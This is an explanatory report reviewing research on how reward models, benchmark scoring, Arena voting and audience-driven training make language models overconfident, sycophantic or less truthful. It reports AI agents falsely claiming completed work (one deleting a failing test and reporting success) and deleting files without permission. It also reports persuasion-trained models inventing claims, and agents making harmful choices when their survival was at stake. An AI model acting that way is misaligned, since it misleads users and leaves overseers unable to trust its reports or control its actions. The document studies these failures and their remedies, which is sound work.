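It makes sense to trust a confident answer more if the model has good reason to be confident. Hedges are useful if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, because people then know where to be careful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this by adding hedges to an AI partner's contributions in two ways. In one condition, the researchers knew which contributions were wrong and hedged only those. In the other, they used a measure of the AI's own uncertainty to choose where to hedge, and 69% of the hedges fell on errors.

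| Contribution | Accepted without hedging condition | Accepted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged by the researchers | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong, hedged by the AI's uncertainty | 57% | 41% |
| Right, but hedged by the AI's uncertainty | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, but missed by the AI's uncertainty | 56% | 62% |

The researchers' hedges helped people reject errors without significantly reducing their acceptance of correct contributions. The AI's hedges helped people catch some errors but also appeared to make them less likely to accept good answers, and may have made errors without a hedge look safer. The experiment was small, with only 36 wrong contributions hedged by the researchers, and the overall differences in the AI-hedged condition were not statistically significant. The pattern still illustrates how a model that hedges in the wrong places can do harm even if it hedges about as often as it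 should.

Models can also learn to hedge because it earns reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained models to describe images, using a judge that compared the claims in different descriptions. A model could try to game this judge by hedging systematically, so the researchers allowed each description some uncertain phrases, with a larger allowance for longer ones, and reduced the reward for any beyond that. One extra hedge lowered the reward by about 10%, and five lowered it by about 39%. This lets a model express honest doubt about a blurry sign but discourages it from writing "possibly" before every claim.

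Voters are sometimes right to mark down hedged answers. A correct answer is better than "I don't know," and a page of warnings before a simple fact wastes the reader's time. Voting becomes a problem when voters penalize doubt just as much where it would have prevented a mistake.

### Reward models that penalize doubt

A reward model should rank a direct, correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. *One Bias After Another* tested this order by adding phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers. Every reward model it tested scored wrong answers significantly higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was on the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy at picking that answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

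A chat model trained on such scores would learn to sound sure whether or not it was right. But the bias seems correctable. The researchers found a pattern in each reward model's internal activity that tracked hedging, and reducing that pattern's influence on the score significantly reduced the bias in every model they tested.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback and then asked people with limited time to judge their answers. The training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct, and people approved a larger share of the wrong ones.

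More recent work found related side effects in newer models. In the *BIASREDUCER* study, Liu and colleagues trained two small chat models on scores from a public reward model. Sycophancy, as rated by Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 0.06 to 0.08 in one and from 0.06 to 0.11 in the other, while answer quality improved only slightly. Training on a corrected reward model lowered sycophancy to 0.04 and 0.03, with answer quality at least about as good. The correction could also target confidence, but the published results cover only sycophancy and wordiness, so they don't show whether the models' answers became less confident.

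Replacing people with AI judges may not solve the problem. Arena found in September 2026 that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose them. If a model already tends to sound certain, using it as the judge could reinforce that tendency.

### Guessing without an audience

Another explanation for confident mistakes doesn't involve public taste. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because ordinary tests reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

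According to Kalai and colleagues, such errors begin in pretraining. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, their theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This would happen even if all the training data were accurate.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but most tests give it no reason to. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. A model that thinks its answer has a chance p of being right can expect

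p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

points from guessing. Guessing pays when this is more than zero:

p − k + pk > 0, so p(1 + k) > k, so p > k / (1 + k)

| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Guessing pays above this chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, under which any guess is better than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but under its rubric a fair answer containing false statements might score higher than "I don't know".

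They propose telling the model the scoring rule in advance. A test would ask the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and would set the penalty for a wrong answer to match. The penalty for a confidence target t is t / (1 − t), which is 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints it as 2). Some school examinations already work this way. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same scoring rule to reward models in training, and suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis.

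Training experiments support the idea that scoring matters. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) started with Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model that rarely abstained even when it was wrong. The researchers then gave full reward for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and none for a wrong answer. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the model then abstained 27.5% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. If the original model had answered everything, the results for 100 questions would be roughly:

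| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 49 | 51 | 0 | 49 | −1 |
| After | 44 | 28 | 28 | 44 | 16 |

The model gave about five fewer right answers and 22 fewer wrong ones. An ordinary leaderboard would rank it lower than before, but it would score higher than before if the scoring deducted more than about a quarter of a point for each wrong answer.

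Abstaining always earns full marks under that reward, so a model that only maximized it would never answer anything. Something else in the training must have kept the trained model answering, perhaps a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Giving abstention less credit than a correct answer avoids this problem. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied that credit and found that it directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate credit reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

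### What is left for public approval

These experiments involved no voters or users, yet they changed how often models guessed, so overconfidence doesn't require public approval. Public approval could still contribute to it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists both scoring that rewards guesses and human raters who often prefer confident answers as causes, but it doesn't measure how much each contributes.

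Right-or-wrong scoring is a good explanation for why models guess, but human preference may have more to do with why their guesses sound like facts. Such scoring rewards a model for answering, but not always for sounding certain. If a grader looks only at the date, "1874" and "probably 1874, but check the archive" get the same mark. A reward model that penalizes hedging would score the second answer lower.

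Researchers could test whether preference training makes a model sound more certain by training three copies of it: one on right-or-wrong scores alone, one on people's choices between answers, and one on both. They would then measure how often each copy attempted questions it couldn't answer reliably and how certain its answers sounded. If the copy trained on scores alone sounded as certain as the others, preference training would explain little of that certainty.

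Public attention also gives companies more reason to improve the scores that customers and journalists will see, although a benchmark can reward guessing without that attention. Kalai and colleagues want to change the main benchmarks for a similar reason. They doubt that adding hallucination tests would be enough while the leaderboards people follow still reward guessing, and they cite a 2025 report that such tests "have struggled to gain traction".

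Artificial Analysis added a test of whether models can recall facts without guessing to version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The test is only one of ten benchmarks in the index, so a company could still raise its score more by improving on the others.

### Votes and facts at Arena

In July 2026 Arena published a comparison of popularity and accuracy. It extracted more than 2 million factual claims from models' answers and had AI search agents check them. In each battle, it declared a winner based on which answer's claims were more accurate. It could then rank models by votes, by accuracy or by a mixture of the two.

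Models' preference and factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. According to Arena, the rankings differ because refusals contain no false claims but do badly in votes, while long answers full of facts may win votes and contain more errors.

In ordinary chat battles, 87% of claims were true, and answers averaged five claims. If each claim had an independent 87% chance of being true, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the real share may be lower, but a voter who doesn't check could easily reward a false statement.

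The trend over time is more worrying than the weak correlation. Preference scores have risen at nearly every company, but Arena found that only OpenAI's flagship models had steadily become more factual at the same time, which shows that a company can improve on both measures. Google's and Anthropic's had stayed about as factual over the past year, and Google's most factual models were still from the older Gemini 2.5 series.

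xAI's users preferred Grok 4.1 to its predecessor, and xAI reported that it made fewer factual errors. Arena, however, found the Grok 4.1 series much less factual than the original Grok 4. The two factuality results may cover different kinds of questions, but Arena's suggests that the gain in popularity did not come from greater accuracy. Later Grok models recovered some accuracy, although voters liked one of them, Grok 4.3, far less.

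None of this proves that pursuing votes made any model less accurate. Companies changed many things between versions, and Arena's check has limits. Arena's help page, *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, calls the check "very pedantic" and warns that it may not match what people find most useful. For example, a slightly wrong date in an otherwise excellent explanation could count against a model more than it should.

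The combined ranking handles abstention better than a plain vote. If one answer makes checkable claims and the other makes none, they tie on facts if the claims are true, and the first answer loses on facts if they are false. Saying "I don't know" about the bridge would therefore score better on facts than a wrong guess, though it could still lose the vote. Facts count for 25% of the combined score by default, but visitors have to switch this ranking on. The ordinary leaderboard, which most visitors presumably see first, leaves out fact-checking.

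### Claims of work not done

Agents can be overconfident about their own work as well as about facts. An agent may report that it tested a shop's checkout when it didn't, and the owner is even less likely to notice the error than someone reading a wrong date.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent that was converting a set of tests couldn't convert one of them, so it deleted that test and reported the conversion as complete, with a green check mark. Its private reasoning had mentioned the deletion, so it had the information it needed to give an honest report.

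On October 8, 2026, Arena released the Alignment Index, a leaderboard that tests models for false claims of completed work, misattribution and unrequested actions. Arena says the index compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, but even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks when they hadn't.

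An even split would give each model about 3,300 sessions. If a typical model misrepresented its work in 2% of them, as in Zhang's data, that sample would be large enough to distinguish it from a model that did so in 3%, but not to rank models whose rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

Arena reports that alignment has improved across generations of models. This counts against the idea that competition for approval is making agents less honest about their work. But the alignment index combines several kinds of failure, so an overall improvement could come mostly from agents deleting fewer files. A separate trend for false claims would be better evidence about honesty.

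Agents also sound more certain than they are when they disagree with users. In its description of the agent leaderboard, Arena (2026) reports that agents' pushback is usually "bluster", meaning that they sound firm but rarely hold their position under further pressure. Because an agent's tone is a poor guide to whether it is right, a user may accept a bad decision by giving in at the first objection, or talk the agent out of a good one by insisting.

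## Experiments that train directly for audience response

An experiment can isolate the effect of pursuing approval, which comparisons of released models can't do, by training one model only on an audience's choices and comparing its behavior before and after. The most direct test of this kind is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), whose title refers to competitive success that sacrifices honesty and safety. An AI model played the audience and chose between two messages. The results therefore measure simulated preference and include no actual sharing, although El and Zou describe the social media results as engagement.

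### Twenty film characters choose a post

El and Zou started with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

For each training item, the model wrote two messages, reasoning before each. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character wrote down their thoughts and picked the product they would buy, the candidate they would support or the post they would "like".

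El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices:

- Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message that most personas chose, along with the reasoning behind it.
- Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each persona thought of the two messages.

In every task, the instructions told the model to stay truthful. The social media prompt asked for a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts."

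The trained models then competed against their untrained versions. With text feedback, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons and Llama's speeches won 54.9%. Llama's sales pitches won 56.3% after rejection fine-tuning, while Qwen's pitches won barely more than half with either method.

To look for harm, El and Zou had GPT-4o check every test message. These are the percentages it flagged:

| Behavior | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
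|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Unsupported numbers in speeches | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Unsupported numbers in posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
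| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The paper's most striking result is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, with Qwen going from about 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to about 49. That is a serious change, but 95% of its posts still passed the check. The 16.3% increase in harmful encouragement amounts to about three more posts.

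Some of the abstract's comparisons also mix results from different models. For example, it pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain came from Llama with text feedback and the extra disinformation came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, where vote share rose by only 2.4 percentage points.

### How certain the increases are

El and Zou ran each check three times on the same messages, which measures how consistent GPT-4o is but not how much the rates would vary across new sets of messages. A second experiment with a different simulated audience gives some idea of that variation. The untrained Llama had unsupported numbers in 7.8% of its posts in the first experiment and 5.9% in the second, so a difference of about two points can arise without any training.

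The share of Qwen's posts with unsupported numbers rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, an increase of about four standard errors that is very unlikely to be chance. Most of the other changes could individually be chance. Eighteen of the 20 changes are increases, which makes a general effect more plausible, but they are not all independent because the two training methods share the same baselines.

One flagged post was based on a news report that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no death toll, and the model trained with rejection fine-tuning correctly wrote "at least 78". The model trained with text feedback wrote that the bombing had killed 80. The source did not support that number, though it looks like rounding and few readers would notice it.

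The example also shows a limit of the check, which only detects numbers in a message that aren't in the source. It misses false claims without numbers, and a model that mentions more numbers has more chances to get one wrong. El and Zou labeled 20 examples by hand for each check. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 examples for four of the checks and on 16 for unsafe encouragement.

### Whether the false numbers won the likes

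Unsupported numbers can't explain most of Qwen's gain on social media, although the idea of a bargain suggests that the model won likes by being less honest. Its posts won 7.5 points more than the 50% expected by chance, and 4.8% of them contained such a number. Even if those posts had won all their comparisons instead of half, they would have added only 2.4 points, and about two thirds of the gain would still have come from other posts. Llama's posts also became more popular while containing fewer unsupported numbers. A company might therefore be able to remove the false posts and keep most of the benefit.

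The audience's choices may not explain the whole increase in false numbers either. Suppose a share p of posts has some trait, and the audience always prefers a post with it to one without. The winner of a pair then lacks the trait only if both posts lack it:

share among winners = 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

For p = 1.7%, this gives about 3.3%, so one round of imitating winners can at most roughly double the frequency of a rare trait. Qwen reached 4.0% with rejection fine-tuning, which only imitates winners. The extra 0.7 points could be chance, but fine-tuning itself might also have made the model less factually accurate, regardless of the audience's choices.

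*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, describes fine-tuning the same Llama model on harmless but unusual text, including 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. This too produced "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training leads to broader harmful behavior. El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones. Adding a comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages instead of winners would show how much of the change came from the audience.

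### How realistic the audience was

The simulated readers saw two posts but not the news article, so they couldn't tell that a death toll was wrong. People scrolling through a feed often don't see the article either, but they may have read the news elsewhere. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalize false claims that a simulated audience accepts.

El and Zou tested the Llama sales pitches on people recruited online. The 38 people who passed attention checks made 925 choices between descriptions of 49 products. They chose the version from the model trained with text feedback 520 times, or 56.2%, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%.

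The result is encouraging for the simulation but less certain than it looks. El and Zou treat the 925 choices as independent, which puts the result 3.8 standard errors from an even split. But about 19 people judged each pair, and they probably often agreed because one description was better. If two people's choices on the same pair had a correlation of 0.2, the result would be only about 1.8 standard errors away. The test also covered only sales and didn't examine whether people favored the misleading descriptions.

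Other work gives reasons to doubt that language models respond like a social media audience. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.17 million answers on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. When asked to write more engaging answers, models added explicit reasoning and structure, while the answers that real users voted for stood out more for emotion and memorable expression. A formula fitted to the models' version of engaging writing had almost no correlation with real votes (−0.04 to −0.10). The study tested models as writers, so a model playing Dorothy might judge differently. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) notes that models are more pleasant than social media users tend to be, and reports that training on social media data usually brings their answers closer to human opinions.

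The choice of simulated audience also affected El and Zou's results. In their second experiment, they replaced the film characters with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The trained models still won more comparisons, and populism and sales misrepresentation still rose. But on average, disinformation in speeches didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Unsupported numbers in posts increased only for Qwen with text feedback. The effect on populism and sales misrepresentation therefore looks more general than the effect on disinformation.

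### Small models and commercial training

Both main models are far smaller than the ones companies sell, and each went through the training data only once. El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated the audience. Rejection fine-tuning improved its results with the film characters, but text feedback made its posts slightly less popular than before training. OpenAI's service blocked training on the election task but allowed it on the sales and social media tasks.

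El and Zou trained only for the audience's choices. Companies that train on user signals usually add other rewards, as Meta did in its test of hearts, and these could prevent much of the harm. But a company may also train for many more rounds, and a rare trait soon becomes common if its frequency doubles each round.

### Persuading a stubborn juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment with longer training in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor, and a larger one played a juror who initially put the probability of conviction at 10%. The prosecutor had three turns to argue its case from a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was the change in the juror's belief, which measures persuasion rather than preference, engagement or sharing.

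After 100 training steps, the prosecutor raised the juror's belief by 86 percentage points on average, up from 49 points before training for the smaller of two models and 37 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

Some of this seems to have been confusion rather than deliberate lying. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing their own false claims, especially when asked mid-trial. But even when Wei and colleagues trained the models to detect invented claims almost perfectly, the models used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before.

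Prompts that listed acceptable and unacceptable tactics helped at first, as did examples of honest arguments, but most of the benefit disappeared during training. Penalizing forbidden tactics directly worked better. Together with the prompts and examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, the penalty reduced these tactics by 72% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger. The models still became 31% and 49% more persuasive, compared with about 76% and 132% without the penalty. The same AI judge set the penalties and counted the forbidden tactics afterward, so some of the measured reduction may come from the models using tactics it misses.

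Honesty and success don't always conflict. In the Old Bailey experiment, logical arguments also tended to persuade the juror. *MemeEconomy* (2026) had AI agents compete for karma, a popularity score, without training them. The more ethical agents tended to earn higher returns (correlation 0.37). But when the agents' survival was at stake, several made harmful choices more often and acknowledged the harm less.

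### Popular posts as training data

Training on popular content can also affect a model that isn't rewarded for popularity. Xing, Hong and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) by continuing to pretrain four small models on posts from Twitter, now X. They defined junk as posts with fewer than 30 tokens and a total of more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and none of these reactions. The total includes shares but doesn't separate them from other reactions.

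Each model trained on 1.22 million tokens of one kind of post, three times over, and then practiced following instructions. The next table compares the results on grade-school science questions, which the models answered with step-by-step reasoning, and on finding information in long texts:

| Model | Reasoning, comparison posts | Reasoning, junk | Long texts, comparison posts | Long texts, junk |
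|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 57.2 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 | 83.5 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 | 31.4 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 86.4 | 94.1 | 93.3 |

Every model did worse after training on junk, but Llama, which supplies the study's headline results, lost far more on reasoning than the others. When asked to find the most common words in a long text, it scored 52.3 after training on junk and 83.7 after training on the comparison posts. The junk-trained Llama skipped some or all of the reasoning in most of its wrong answers to the science questions.

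Short posts could explain that habit, so Xing and colleagues also tested length and popularity separately. Selecting posts by popularity alone lowered Llama's reasoning score by 16.6 points compared with unpopular posts, while selecting short posts over long ones lowered it by 10.0. For long texts, post length mattered more than popularity. Popular posts therefore seem to do some harm that their length doesn't explain. They may differ in tone or subject, since the junk posts were also angrier and more negative.

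Part of Llama's decline came from the extra training. Its reasoning score was 77.2 before the experiment and 66.6 after the same amount of training on ordinary web text. Training on junk lowered it to 57.2, so about half of the loss would have happened with ordinary text too. Randomly chosen tweets gave 66.8, almost the same as web text. But with long texts, random tweets caused most of the decline that junk did.

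Attempts to repair the model had limited success. Xing and colleagues gave the junk-trained Llama up to ten times as many instruction examples, or up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text. The best results were still 17.3 points below the original model's on reasoning and 9 points below on long texts. Asking the model to criticize its own answers made them worse, while criticism from GPT-4o-mini helped considerably. However, these repairs involved far less training than a commercial model receives.

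The share of junk in the training data was also unusually high. When junk made up 20% of the posts instead of 100%, Llama's reasoning score was 71.2, less than a point below its score with no junk, and its long-text score matched its no-junk score. Smaller training updates also reduced the harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that sufficiently large models can tolerate a great deal of low-quality text in pretraining, though its junk was random or shuffled words, which are unlikely to teach a model the habits of viral posts. A company that adds some popular posts to a large, varied collection probably has little reason to expect losses like Llama's.

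### Imitating viral text or earning a reward for it

The brain rot study used popularity to select human-written posts for training the model, but it did not reward the model for writing popular answers. *Moloch's Bargain* had an audience judge the model's own messages, then trained the model to make the winning messages more likely. The model could therefore learn a tactic that its audience liked even if no person had ever posted it. It could also develop that tactic further over repeated rounds, whereas a model that imitates a fixed set of posts gains nothing from more training once it has learned them.

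The two kinds of training also need different remedies. A company can keep viral posts out of its training data, but that won't help if a reward model still gives higher scores to the qualities that made those posts popular.

*KARMA* (2026) tested training for audience response with a reward model based on karma, the score Reddit users give posts by voting. In one version, the chat model learned from this reward without seeing any Reddit text. It became less toxic and better at understanding implied meaning, but scored lower on both tests of factual ability. Karma measures approval rather than sharing, but the result suggests that rewarding popularity can make a model less accurate even without showing it popular posts.
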